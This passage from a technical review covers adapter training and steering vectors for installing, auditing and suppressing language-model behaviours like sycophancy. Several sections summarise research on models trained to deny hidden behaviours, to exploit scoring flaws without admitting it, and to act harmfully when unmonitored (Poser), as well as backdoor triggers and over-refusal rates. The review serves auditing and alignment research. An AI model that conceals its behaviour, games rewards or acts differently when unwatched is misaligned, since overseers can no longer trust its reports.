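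They installed each behaviour in two ways, both with rank-64 adapters and a single pass over the data. One dataset took the usual approach, mixing 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour with 3,000 ordinary ones, which amounts to only 750 updates in batches of eight. The other consisted of 40,000 invented documents and no demonstrations. The documents described evaluations in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. A system prompt later told the trained model that it was PRISM-4.

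Many of the resulting models readily described their behaviour when asked. To make them harder to audit, the researchers froze the first adapter, trained a second one to keep the model from confessing, and added the two together. Combining 14 behaviours with two installation methods and two ways of training against confession gave 56 models. A judge scored each model on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and all 56 showed it more than the untrained model did. Separate adapters can therefore install a behaviour and train the model to deny it, so a model's answer to "Do you flatter people?" is poor evidence of whether it does.

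An automated investigator then tried to identify each behaviour through chat and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It often missed deference to users, which it found in 17 of 64 runs, compared with 41 of 64 when it also had summaries of long conversations generated by another auditing program. This is a reason to test the sycophancy adapter over several turns, since a model may give way only after the second or third objection.

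### Personas in small models

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained 11 personas into each of three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The personas included a sarcastic, a poetic, a sycophantic and a deliberately harmful one. Each starts as a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, such as a promise to find thoughtful ways to introduce levity.

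A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The small model answered the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then trained a rank-64 adapter on the small model to raise the probability of the larger model's answers relative to its own.

In the second stage, the trained model wrote about its own character in response to ten prompts, 1,000 times each, and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. Supervised training on these 12,000 texts produced another rank-64 adapter, which the researchers merged with the first. The second stage made the personas harder to dislodge. In one test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation and the trained model had to continue. A classifier's score for recognising the personas, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.79 after the first stage to 0.95 after both for Llama, from 0.66 to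 0.86 for Qwen, and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma.

The researchers also told the models to drop any role-play and answer naturally. Personas set by a system prompt often disappeared. Steered personas were much more robust than prompted ones on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen, and trained personas were the most robust on average. An LLM judge also found the trained models' replies more coherent than the steered ones in 78% of comparisons on Llama, 94% on Qwen and 82% on Gemma.

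Those coherence figures may be too high, because the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also wrote the training answers. LLM judges tend to favour their own writing, and the adapters had learned to imitate GLM's. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge a risk of circularity in their use of model-based classifiers and suggest human raters and other judges as a check.

They also had each model choose between pairs of traits, drawn from about 150, and measured which ones it tended to express. Training for a trait lowered the models' preference for its opposites, even though the constitutions described only desired behaviour. The "flourishing" persona, which tells hard truths, became less inclined to sycophancy than the gentler "loving" one. Installing a suitable trait may therefore suppress an unwanted one, though the test measured only which trait a model picks, not whether it corrects a user's mistake.

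Training had mixed effects on ability in Maiya and colleagues' results, although they conclude that it caused no notable loss except in the harmful persona. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and 47.4% with the loving one, with standard errors of about 1.2 points. Its score on WinoGrande, a test of resolving pronouns, rose from 59.5% to about 70%.

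### Adapters for self-report

An adapter can also add a behaviour that appears only when someone turns the adapter on. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, trained an "honest persona" that reviews the main model's replies. The main model answers with the adapter off. The operator then turns the adapter on and inserts a short instruction, and the persona writes a review ending in PASS or FAIL. The operator deletes the review before the conversation continues, so the persona can't change what users see.

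To make the training data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tasks with two system prompts each, one neutral and one that encouraged a fault, for example by telling the model not to upset the author of an essay. The target model answered each task with one of the two prompts. Claude, which had seen both prompts, then reviewed the answer, and a filter kept cases in which the fault was real but hard to spot from the answer alone. This produced 28,321 examples on 11 topics from six models.

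The main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in a scoring system and never admit doing so. One such flaw was a preference for replies that mention countries' populations. The honest persona flagged 96.6% of the replies that exploited a flaw and passed 95.3% of the clean ones, an average of 96.0%.

Dietz and colleagues compare this with a baseline near 0%, which is misleading because a model that denies everything catches none of the bad replies but passes all the clean ones, giving it 50% accuracy on the same measure. An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, which had no information about the invented flaws, reached 72.2% by reading the replies. It was not trained as a reviewer, so the remaining gap could come from reviewer training as well as from access to the main model's activations. The written reviews are better evidence of that access, because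 they often named the invented flaws and even the fictional study behind them.

The method also worked on a smaller model. On Qwen3-14B, the persona was right 93.9% of the time on topics it had trained on and 90.6% on new ones. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, scored 88.2% and 81.0%. The persona did badly at detecting fabricated statistics unless its training had covered them, perhaps because the model has no internal record of having made up a number.

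Shenoy and colleagues gave hundreds of copies of a base model different known behaviours, then trained a single adapter that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. On new behaviours of the same general kinds, the descriptions were right 77.3% of the time with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 but only 37.7% with the 0.6-billion-parameter one, although smaller models are easier to adapt.

Such an adapter can also fail without warning. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried one on seven behaviours in Qwen3-14B. Its rate of correct reports ranged from 1.00 to 0.00, depending on the behaviour and on how the model had acquired it. Where it missed, more than 95% of replies described behaviours that the model didn't have. They also propose training a separate adapter for each model to keep a direction associated with the model's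 fine-tuning data active while the model describes itself. This method detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of invented ones, but it requires the model's fine-tuning data.

### Suppression by training replacement answers

The simplest way to suppress a behaviour is to install another in its place. The developer collects inputs that bring out the unwanted reply, pairs each with a better reply and trains as before. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) showed early on that adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, made LLaMA models considerably safer without a significant loss on standard tests. With too many such examples, the models also began to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Later projects have mostly tried to make models safer without causing these refusals or reducing the models' abilities.

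Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, seem especially sensitive to full fine-tuning. Training them this way on refusals makes them safer but worse at reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, repeated that training with rank-1 adapters on the MLP matrices of three models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The adapters made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and accuracy on mathematics, science and code stayed close to the original, with slight drops for some models and gains for others. Adapting only the middle 16 layers of the 14-billion-parameter model worked almost as well as adapting all 48.

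Their explanation is based on how many directions a weight change uses. They measure this by dividing the sum of a matrix's squared singular values (the strengths of its independent directions) by the largest squared value. A matrix with strengths 10, 1 and 1 scores 102/100 = 1.02, so it is nearly one-dimensional. A matrix with ten equal strengths scores 10. When the 14-billion-parameter model was fully fine-tuned on refusals, the changes to most layers scored between 40 and 100, even though a rank-1 change is enough to produce refusals. The extra directions may be what disturbs reasoning.

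In a simplified linear model, Xue and Mirzasoleiman prove that the damage to the old task is at most about Δ/D of the error that a model ignorant of the task would make. Δ is the adapter's surplus rank, so a rank-8 adapter for a rank-1 job has Δ = 7. D is the old task's score on the measure above. With Δ = 7, the bound is about 6% of that error if D is 118 and about 47% if D is 15.

The proof assumes that the two tasks use entirely separate directions, and nobody knows D for reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested one prediction, that the method works less well when the old ability is simpler. On Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without special reasoning training, the adapters no longer gave a good balance between safety and instruction following. This agrees with the theory, but the model was also much smaller than the others, so size could be the reason. In either case, a rank-1 adapter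 may weaken a small chat model's other abilities.

### Suppression by subtraction

The second route is to train an adapter to show the unwanted behaviour and then subtract the adapter from the model's weights. The idea predates its use with LoRA. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) describes fine-tuning a language model on highly toxic comments and subtracting the resulting change in weights from the original model. The edited model produced toxic outputs one-sixth as often as the original and predicted ordinary text about as well. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did worse on both measures.

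Subtracting an adapter gives the weights W − λ(α/r)BA, where λ sets the strength. Only one of A and B should change sign, because (−B)(−A) = BA. *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations* (2023) applies subtraction to a LoRA-trained version of LLaMA and gives before-and-after examples. When asked to insult someone on the internet, the model complied before the subtraction and declined after it, and the reply's toxicity score fell from 0.943 to 0.001. On a milder prompt about people with foolish opinions, the score fell only from 0.133 to 0.084.

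Subtraction assumes that reversing the direction in weight space that adds a behaviour will remove it. This is plausible because Hu and colleagues found that an adapter mostly amplified directions already present in the model. But their adapter was so much larger than the original weights along those directions that subtracting all of it would leave far larger weights of the opposite sign. The strength λ therefore needs tuning, with tests of both the behaviour and ordinary ability.

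A second difficulty is that an adapter learns more than the trait. One trained on sycophantic replies also learns about answering questions, so subtracting it would remove some of that knowledge. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2023) proposes extracting the harmful part of a rank-16 adapter and subtracting only that part from a second adapter trained on good data. Contrastive weight steering instead trains one adapter for a trait and another for its opposite, then subtracts one from the other so that whatever they share cancels.

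### A safety adapter that switches on when needed

Replacement training and subtraction both change the model for every input, including those that never showed the problem. *CLEAR* (2026), short for Continuous Latent Adapter Routing, describes an adapter whose strength depends on the prompt. Each adapted matrix computes

h = Wx + g(α/r)BAx

where g is a number between 0 and 1 from a small network called a gate. The gate reads the activations at three layers while the model processes the prompt with the adapter off. Its score then applies to every adapted matrix and every token of the reply. If g is 0, the model is exactly the original. The price is an extra pass over the prompt, and since g varies, nobody can merge the adapter into the weights.

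Training uses 261,559 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and harmless requests that includes harmless ones that look harmful. The adapter has rank 8, applies to the query and value matrices, and trains only on harmful prompts with safe replies. The gate learns to score harmful prompts high and harmless ones low, with extra weight on the confusing cases. A further penalty, max(0, m − (g_harmful − g_harmless)), applies when the harmful prompt's score doesn't exceed the harmless prompt's by at least the margin m. With m = 0.7, scores of 0.8 and 0.3 give a penalty of 0.2, and scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give none.

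The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are percentages, each the median of three runs. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, and a classifier judges whether the model carried them out. XSTest contains unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Harmful completions, HarmBench | Unsafe prompts refused, XSTest | Safe prompts refused, XSTest | GSM8K | MMLU |
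|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.25 | 88.5 | 2.8 | 75.06 | 66.76 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.00 | 94.0 | 10.8 | 66.34 | 63.86 |
| Always-on adapter | 0.00 | 82.5 | 6.4 | 66.72 | 64.18 |
| Gated adapter | 0.50 | 92.5 | 4.8 | 73.46 | 63.62 |

The gated adapter cut harmful completions from 32.3% to 0.5% and lost only 1.6 points on GSM8K. Its GSM8K score was 7.1 points higher than full fine-tuning's and 6.7 points higher than the always-on adapter's, though the always-on adapter was marginally safer on HarmBench. The gated model scored lowest of the four on MMLU, which is odd if the gate stays closed on harmless questions. The gate may open partway on some of them.

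On Gemma-2-2B, the gated adapter reduced harmful completions from 9.5% to zero. It scored 41.6% on GSM8K, compared with 38.2% for the always-on adapter and 46.5% for the original model. But it refused 9.6% of the safe XSTest prompts, twice as many as the original model. The gate's design had a large effect. In one comparison, the GSM8K score was 34.4% when the gate read one layer and 41.9% when it read three.

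Results on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters look even better. Harmful completions fell to 2% or less at every size, and GSM8K scores changed by about one point at most. It isn't clear that the gate produced these results. In the three smaller models, the average gate score was less than 0.1 higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, so the adapter ran at almost the same strength on both. The gate may still have separated mathematics problems from harmful requests better than these averages suggest. Testing an always-on adapter on the same models would show whether the gate made a difference, but the adapted models were compared only with the originals.

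The always-on baseline for Llama and Gemma may also be weaker than it needs to be. It adapts only attention matrices, which Dettmers and colleagues and Thinking Machines Lab found to be the worst placement, and the listed settings include only one learning rate. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's always-on adapters, placed on MLP matrices, did much less damage, but they used different models and data.

Gating an adapter for sycophancy would be harder. The gate could probably detect that the user has stated an opinion or objected, since the activations carry that information. But either the gate would also have to detect whether the user is right, or the adapter would have to handle both cases. *CLEAR* also tests its gate only on single-turn conversations, whereas much sycophancy appears in the second turn.

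### Evidence that a behaviour is gone

A low-rank adapter leaves the original weights in place, so whatever produced the old behaviour is mostly still in the network. Good scores on a test set don't show that the behaviour will stay suppressed on other inputs.

With the always-on safety adapter, the same Gemma model completed 1% of HarmBench requests. When the researchers added small disturbances to its activations, optimised to restore harmful replies, it completed between 31% and 54% of 100 such requests, depending on the layer. The gated model, with an additional defence that pulls activations towards their normal range, completed 0–18%. An attacker who can alter activations already controls the model, so this is not an everyday threat, but the result shows that the training had made harmful replies unlikely without making them hard to restore.

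Changing the prompt format is an easier test. Sheshadri and colleagues let their investigator prompt the models with plain text to continue instead of chat messages, and gave it a helper model to write varied openings. Its success rate rose from 35.5% to 58.0%. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents and been trained not to confess it with supervised training alone, the rate rose from 40.2% to 86.6%. The advantage largely disappeared for models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and been trained not to confess it with KTO. Finding nothing with plain-text prompts is therefore only limited evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour.

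A behaviour that seems suppressed can also reappear in particular contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines models with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples leads to broadly harmful conduct. Three common remedies, including mixing in harmless data and training on good conversations afterwards, made the models look fine on standard tests. But the models still behaved as badly as untreated ones when the context contained certain cues, which were hard to predict. Similarly, an adapter might suppress sycophancy on trivia questions like those in its training data, while the model still gives way to a user who mentions being a doctor. Tests should therefore vary the topic, the user's claimed expertise and the tone of the objection as well as the questions.

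Inspecting the weights doesn't reliably show whether a behaviour is still suppressed either. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) studies models that were fine-tuned further after a steering direction was built permanently into their weights. The later training reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average, and never more than 2%, yet in some models the behaviour returned substantially because other changes to the weights outweighed the edit. The same could plausibly happen to a safety or sycophancy adapter, so anyone who trains a model further should measure the suppressed behaviour again, even if the adapter's own weights haven't changed.

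## What a steering vector is and when it fails

To apply a steering vector at a chosen layer, the program replaces the activation h at each selected token position with

h + αd

where d is the steering vector, which has as many numbers as the activation, and α is the steering coefficient. A positive α pushes activations along d and a negative α pushes them the other way, so one vector can serve to strengthen a behaviour or to weaken it. Every input gets the same push, but the effect on the reply still varies, because h differs between inputs and the later layers process the sum in a nonlinear way.

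Researchers obtain d in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both results are called "steering vectors". To get an extracted vector, they record activations on contrasting examples and subtract one set from the other. To get a trained vector, they use gradient descent on a loss over the model's outputs, much like training an adapter. Most of the evidence that steering is unreliable concerns extracted vectors.

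### Extracted vectors

The simplest method, activation addition, needs only one pair of texts. As Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, recounts, Turner and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and used the difference to shift the sentiment of a model's text. Contrastive activation addition, or CAA, which Panickssery and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages over hundreds of pairs:

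d = (1/N) Σ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Here xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ⁺ is an answer that shows the behaviour and yᵢ⁻ is one that doesn't. In one of Braun's datasets, the prompt offers $10 now or $100 after a week. The two texts differ only in the last letter, which picks the impatient option in one and the patient option in the other. Subtracting removes what the two texts share, such as the topic, and averaging reduces what is specific to a single pair.

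The persona vectors method, from researchers at Anthropic, uses contrasting instructions to compute a steering vector. Bas and Novak (2025) use this method in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They write five prompts that call for a trait and five that call for its opposite or for neutral behaviour, combine each with 20 questions, and take the difference between the two groups' mean activations. This suits traits such as neuroticism, which are hard to express in a one-letter answer.

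Other methods keep the paired differences but summarise them differently, for example by taking their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reviews the main options and chooses the difference of means as simpler and better supported.

### A sycophancy vector, step by step

To build a CAA vector for sycophancy in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a researcher could start with 250 multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a wrong option. Braun chose 250 after testing how quickly such vectors stop changing as the dataset grows. Each question yields two texts, one ending in the letter the user suggested and one in the correct letter. The sycophantic answer should be A in half the questions and B in the other half, or the vector will partly encode a preference for one letter.

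The researcher runs all 500 texts through the model, records one layer's residual stream at the final letter, and averages the differences across questions. If activations had only two numbers and two questions gave differences of (2, 0) and (1, 1), the steering vector would be their mean, (1.5, 0.5). To make the model less sycophantic, the researcher picks a negative coefficient α. With α = −1, an activation of (4, 3) becomes (2.5, 2.5).

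A steering vector's effect depends heavily on the layer where it is added. Braun, who used layer 13 of the 32 in Llama 2 7B, reports that Panickssery and colleagues usually got the largest effects near the middle of the network. Bas and Novak used layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. A plausible reason is that early layers don't yet represent what the user is claiming, while late layers leave little remaining computation for the vector to influence. For a 28-layer model, layers 10 to 16 would be a sensible range to try. The researcher should add the vector at the layer it came from, because Panickssery and colleagues found that moving it far from there sharply reduced its effect.

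CAA computes its vector from activations at one position, where the model picks an answer letter, but adds it at every position after the user's prompt. The vector therefore has to work throughout a free-text reply, which may contribute to the gap Raj found between multiple-choice and free-text results.

Coefficients from different papers are not comparable unless the vectors have the same length. Braun's default is α = 1 with the raw mean difference, while Bas and Novak tried values from 1 to 20. If d has length 4, α = 2 adds a vector of length 8. Someone who first rescales d to length 1 needs α = 8 for the same change. As with an adapter's learning rate, the researcher should try several values and compare the results on new questions.

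### Trained vectors

To train a vector instead, the researcher freezes the model, adds αd during every forward pass, and computes the loss on the replies the model ought to give. If gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at position t, then

∂L/∂d = α Σ gₜ

summed over the positions where the program adds the vector. Each update moves d in the direction that would most reduce the loss if every position had to move the same way. An extracted vector records how activations differ when the behaviour is present, whereas a trained vector is the push that produced the desired output in training. The two need not point in the same direction.

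Any loss that works for an adapter can also train a steering vector. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* describes one such loss, reference-free preference steering (RePS). One part of the objective adds the vector d to the activation h and favours a reply that shows the concept over a neutral one. The other part removes the activation's component along d, replacing h with h − (h·d)d when d has length 1, and favours the neutral reply. This trains a single vector to both strengthen and suppress the concept.

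### Why one coefficient doesn't suit every input

Suppose the model is choosing between two letters, and m is the logit of the letter the user suggested minus the logit of the other. The model agrees with the user when m is above zero. Suppose steering with α = −1 lowers m by 2 on every question.

Setting α = −1 lowers m by 2. On a question where the user is wrong and m is 1, this brings m to −1 and the model gives the correct answer. On another where the user is wrong and m is 5, m only falls to 3 and the model still agrees with the mistake. Setting α = −3 lowers m by 6 and fixes both. On a third question, the user is right and m is 4. At α = −1, m is 2 and the model still agrees, but at α = −3, m drops to −2 and the model rejects a correct statement. Neither coefficient works for all three questions.

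Braun suggests that a large coefficient can also push activations outside the range the later layers were trained on, which would explain incoherent text. The coefficient must be large enough to overcome the model's initial preference but small enough to keep activations within that range, and there may be no single value that works for all inputs. Some methods therefore vary the coefficient with the context.

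The arithmetic above is also valid only if doubling the coefficient doubles the effect, which can be far from true. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different coefficients. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third. He constructed these cases deliberately, so they don't show that ordinary sycophancy vectors behave this way, but they do show that testing a vector at α = 2 doesn't guarantee what it will do at α = 4 or when added to another vector.

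### Which behaviours steer well: a study of 50

Bas and Novak extracted vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 0 to 100 for the target trait, coherence and relevance. The behaviours ranged from double spacing to impersonating Albert Einstein. As a baseline, the same model received an instruction to play the part. These are the average trait scores for four of the five categories:

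| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits (such as extraversion) | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment (such as deception and sycophancy) | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes (such as a pirate or a vegan) | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures (such as Marie Curie) | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth category, style and format, was mixed. Steering worked for double spacing, but often did worse than the baseline on capital letters.

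Bas and Novak's explanation is that steering can shift a disposition but can't supply knowledge. A vector for Marie Curie might change the tone of a reply without bringing in the facts of her life. The model evidently has those facts, since it plays her well when prompted, but adding a constant vector at one layer doesn't seem to retrieve them. Bas and Novak steered only at layer 15, and they acknowledge that a different layer might work better for some behaviours.

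Sycophancy was one of the behaviours for which steering improved most over prompting. But those vectors made the model more sycophantic, which doesn't guarantee that steering can also make it less so. In Raj's results, steering moved sycophancy scores in both directions but refusal scores in only one.

As the coefficient rose, most trait scores climbed to a peak at low or moderate values and then fell, though a few behaviours, mostly formatting ones, kept improving. Coherence and relevance fell steadily from the start and approached zero at the largest coefficients. Trait scores probably fall because a judge can't detect extraversion in incoherent text. Anyone who tests only one high coefficient could therefore conclude that a vector doesn't work when the coefficient is just too high.

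The ranking of categories is less certain than the table suggests, because Bas and Novak describe it inconsistently. In their account of the coefficient search, persona archetypes and style reached the highest peaks, while personality and misalignment traits peaked lower and declined earlier. But their main results put personality and misalignment ahead of archetypes. Both accounts put public figures last, so that finding looks firmer. The average coherence of 49.3 under steering, against about 88 for prompting, may understate how coherent steering is in practice. It covers all trials, which seem to include coefficients well past the peak that nobody would choose.

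With small datasets, trait scores peaked at low coefficients, while larger datasets gave vectors that could be used at higher coefficients before quality collapsed. Bas and Novak conclude that about 10 examples are enough to find the direction and that 100 or more reduce the noise in it. This makes sense, since noise in d adds an unwanted shift proportional to the coefficient.

### Vectors that fail or reverse

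An average can hide failures on individual inputs. If a vector lowers m by 3 on 70% of questions and raises it by 2 on the rest, the average change is −1.5, which looks like success even though the model has become more sycophantic on 30% of the questions.

Tan and colleagues provided the first systematic evidence of this in 2024, when they tested CAA vectors on Llama 2 7B and the 14B Qwen chat model. Braun reports that a significant portion of inputs were "anti-steerable", meaning that the vector moved the model away from the intended behaviour. According to Bas and Novak, many behaviours stayed unsteerable at every layer and strength that Tan and colleagues tried. Part of the variation came from the models' preference for certain answer tokens, such as A over B, even though the training data were balanced.

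Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, which suggests that success depends more on the behaviour, or the dataset that defines it, than on the particular model. The vectors also had smaller effects when Tan and colleagues changed the instructions around the question, and they transferred best when the model already showed the behaviour without steering. A sycophancy vector built from plain trivia questions may therefore have less effect when an operator adds a long system prompt.

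Braun tested steering vectors in Llama 2 7B on 36 of the same multiple-choice datasets, with 500 test questions per behaviour. He found two properties of the activations that predict which vectors will be reliable.

One factor is how closely the individual differences agree in direction with their mean. Steering was more reliable for behaviours with higher agreement. In the two-number example, (2, 0) and (1, 1) have cosine similarities of 0.95 and 0.89 with the mean (1.5, 0.5), where 1 means the same direction. If the second difference were (−1, 1) instead, the mean would be (0.5, 0.5) and the similarities would be 0.71 and 0, so the steering vector would be at right angles to the second question's difference.

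The other predictor is how cleanly the two sets of activations separate along the steering direction. Better separation went with more reliable steering. Suppose the sycophantic answers average 5 along that direction and the correct ones average 3. If each set has a standard deviation of 0.5, the means are four standard deviations apart and the sets barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 4, the means are only half a standard deviation apart and the sets mostly overlap.

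Bas and Novak report that vector separation doesn't predict success, with a correlation of −0.045 across their 50 behaviours. This seems to contradict Braun's finding, but they measured only the size of the gap between the positive and negative examples, which is 2 in both of the cases just described. Braun's measure also takes the spread into account. Bas and Novak's outcome was also the final trait score, which depends partly on how strongly the model showed the trait before steering. The two findings are compatible if a wide gap doesn't help when the examples are scattered.

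Rewriting the training prompts doesn't appear to solve the problem. Braun compared seven kinds of prompt and got vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well. They also tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the workshop paper that preceded his thesis, found that all seven had a positive effect on average, but each often had the opposite effect on individual samples. Braun concludes that for some behaviours no single direction approximates the model's representation. His evidence comes from an old model and one-letter answers, but the check takes little compute, since a researcher can calculate the cosine similarities for a sycophancy vector from saved activations before tuning anything.

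### An attempt to switch off backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. It is a demanding test for steering because the operator wants to suppress behaviour that ordinary prompts never reveal. In November 2026, *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reported an attempt to suppress backdoors by steering in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers were concerned about the thousands of models on Hugging Face that individuals have modified to remove the tendency to refuse. A backdoor could easily go unnoticed in such a model because its weights already differ from the original.

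Harabor and colleagues first took a direction from a probe of the activations. They built it from the six questions in an Anthropic post, which had reported that simple probes can detect "sleeper agents", Anthropic's term for models with this kind of hidden behaviour. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

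The comparison with random directions makes this result informative. A large enough push in any direction disrupts a model, and a disrupted model may stop producing its backdoored reply along with its normal ones. Without the comparison, some of the probe's apparent successes could have been mistaken for control of the behaviour. For the same reason, any test of a sycophancy vector should include random vectors of the same length.

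A direction can predict a behaviour without controlling it. The probe may detect a signal that accompanies the backdoor but doesn't cause it, so changing the signal would leave the cause in place. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, as one would expect if it lies closer to the cause, but someone who downloads a suspect model doesn't know the trigger needed to build it.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use steering vectors to recover a backdoor's unknown trigger. They assumed that the auditor knows the backdoored action and that the trigger is a meaningful condition, such as the year being 2028, rather than an arbitrary string. They trained steering vectors that make the model perform the action without the trigger, then compared those vectors with interpretable features of the model to guess the trigger. The approach worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic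 settings. So steering may help suppress a backdoor whose trigger is known, but it is not yet a way to make an unknown model safe.

### Better extraction, conditional steering and training

Researchers have responded to these failures in three main ways. One is to extract the vectors more carefully. Some methods discard inconsistent pairs before averaging, which should raise the agreement that Braun measured, and others rescale the differences so that a few very large ones don't dominate. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) proposes GRACE, a training-free method that uses the geometry of the activations to diagnose why a behaviour is hard to steer, guide the construction of the vector and shorten the search for settings. Another method, MiMiC, applies the formula Wh + b instead of adding a constant vector. The matrix W and vector b are computed directly from the data so that the mean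 and covariance of the unwanted activations match those of the desired ones. Since Wh depends on the input, the correction can vary between inputs.

Steering vectors can also come from the model's own neurons. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to how strongly it fires. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selects neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output, and reports that their vectors steer about as well as trained methods. If this holds up, finding a good steering vector doesn't always require gradient descent.

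Conditional steering is meant to stop a fixed vector from acting on inputs that don't need it. In its simplest form, it measures the activation h along a second direction c and adds αd only if c·h exceeds a threshold. The gate in *CLEAR* uses the same idea, and for sycophancy both have difficulty telling whether the user is right. Conditional steering also can't fix a vector that steers the model the wrong way when applied.

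The third response is to train the vector, and it has the strongest results. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares extraction with a shift adapter across nine behaviours and 18 models. A shift adapter is one trained vector per layer, added at every position and identical for every input. Extraction had six variants: three methods, each applied at the best single layer or at every layer. For each run, the researchers used the variant that scored highest on 800 instructions, which favours extraction. Even so, the shift adapter scored 0.68 overall and the best extracted direction 0.17.

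The gap varied widely by behaviour. For writing in bullet points, extraction reached 0.88 and training 0.89. For French, a pirate and a grumpy critic, the extracted vectors did no better than the unsteered model, while the shift adapter reached 0.19 to 0.43. Both methods add a constant to the activations, so the limits of doing that can't fully explain why the extracted pirate vectors failed. The way vectors are extracted may also account for some of the poor results for persona archetypes in Bas and Novak's study.

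Training can also find a usable direction where extraction has failed. Poser is a set of models for testing detection methods, half of which choose harmful actions when the prompt implies that nobody is monitoring them. Its creators built a CAA vector from prompts on which the models behave well, but both adding and subtracting it made the deceptive models choose the harmful action. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes vectors for one of these models, each trained on a single such prompt. Adding the best vector made the model switch to the harmful action in 93.4% of the cases where it had behaved well, and subtracting it made the model switch to the harmless action in 83.4% of the cases where it had behaved badly. Results varied considerably with the training prompt, so a typical attempt would not reach 93.4%, although the median vector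 among those with a large norm also did well.

Training a steering vector also has drawbacks. According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, the procedure is more complex, there are more settings to tune, and the result is harder to interpret. As with an adapter, the training data for a sycophancy vector should include users who are right. The vector adds the same push whether the user is right or wrong, so any difference in how the model treats them has to come from the later layers.

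## When an adapter acts like a steering vector, and when it does not

A trained adapter can affect a reply only by changing the model's activations. If it adds nearly the same vector to them for every input, it is close to a steering vector stored in the weights. If what it adds depends heavily on the input, it may do things that no fixed vector can.

### The link in a rank-1 adapter

Leaving out the scaling factor α/r, a rank-1 adapter changes a matrix's output by

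b(a·x)

Here b is a fixed direction and a·x is a single number computed from the input. A steering vector also adds a fixed direction, but always with the same coefficient. A rank-1 adapter is therefore a steering vector whose coefficient varies from token to token.

How much the adapter's added vector varies depends on the inputs. In the earlier training example, a was (0.5, 0.5), so the adapter added 1.5 times b for the input (1, 2) and nothing for the input (2, −2), whereas a steering vector would have added the same vector for both. If the inputs were (10, 11), (11, 10) and (10, 10), however, a·x would be 10.5, 10.5 and 10, and the same adapter would add nearly the same vector each time.

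An adapter's effect also depends on which matrix it changes. The attention output matrix and the last MLP matrix write to the residual stream, so for these matrices b is a direction in the residual stream. On a query or key matrix, b changes which positions attention reads from, and the effect depends on what is at those positions. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* proves, for a simplified form of attention without the softmax, that rank-1 changes to the value or output matrix always shift the residual stream along one fixed direction, while rank-1 changes to the query or key matrix shift it in directions that depend on the context. In experiments, query and key changes also had to be larger to have a comparable effect on behaviour. An ordinary LoRA adapts all of these matrices, so it combines both kinds of change.

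Adila and colleagues derive a more general link between weight changes and activation edits. For small changes, adding ΔW to one of the MLP's first matrices has the same form as editing the activation h that enters the block, with ΔWh taking the place of WΔh. Changing the last MLP matrix adds a term that an edit after the block can reproduce, but no edit before it can. The matching edit depends on h, so the derivation links weight changes to edits computed from each activation, as in ReFT, and not to fixed vectors. The derivation may also fail when the changes are large.

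A steering vector can be stored exactly and permanently in a model's weights. In most models, adding a bias d to the last matrix of an MLP block makes the block output Wx + d, which adds d to the residual stream at every position. The important difference is therefore whether the change depends on the input, not whether it is made to the weights or the activations.

### Splitting an adapter's output in two

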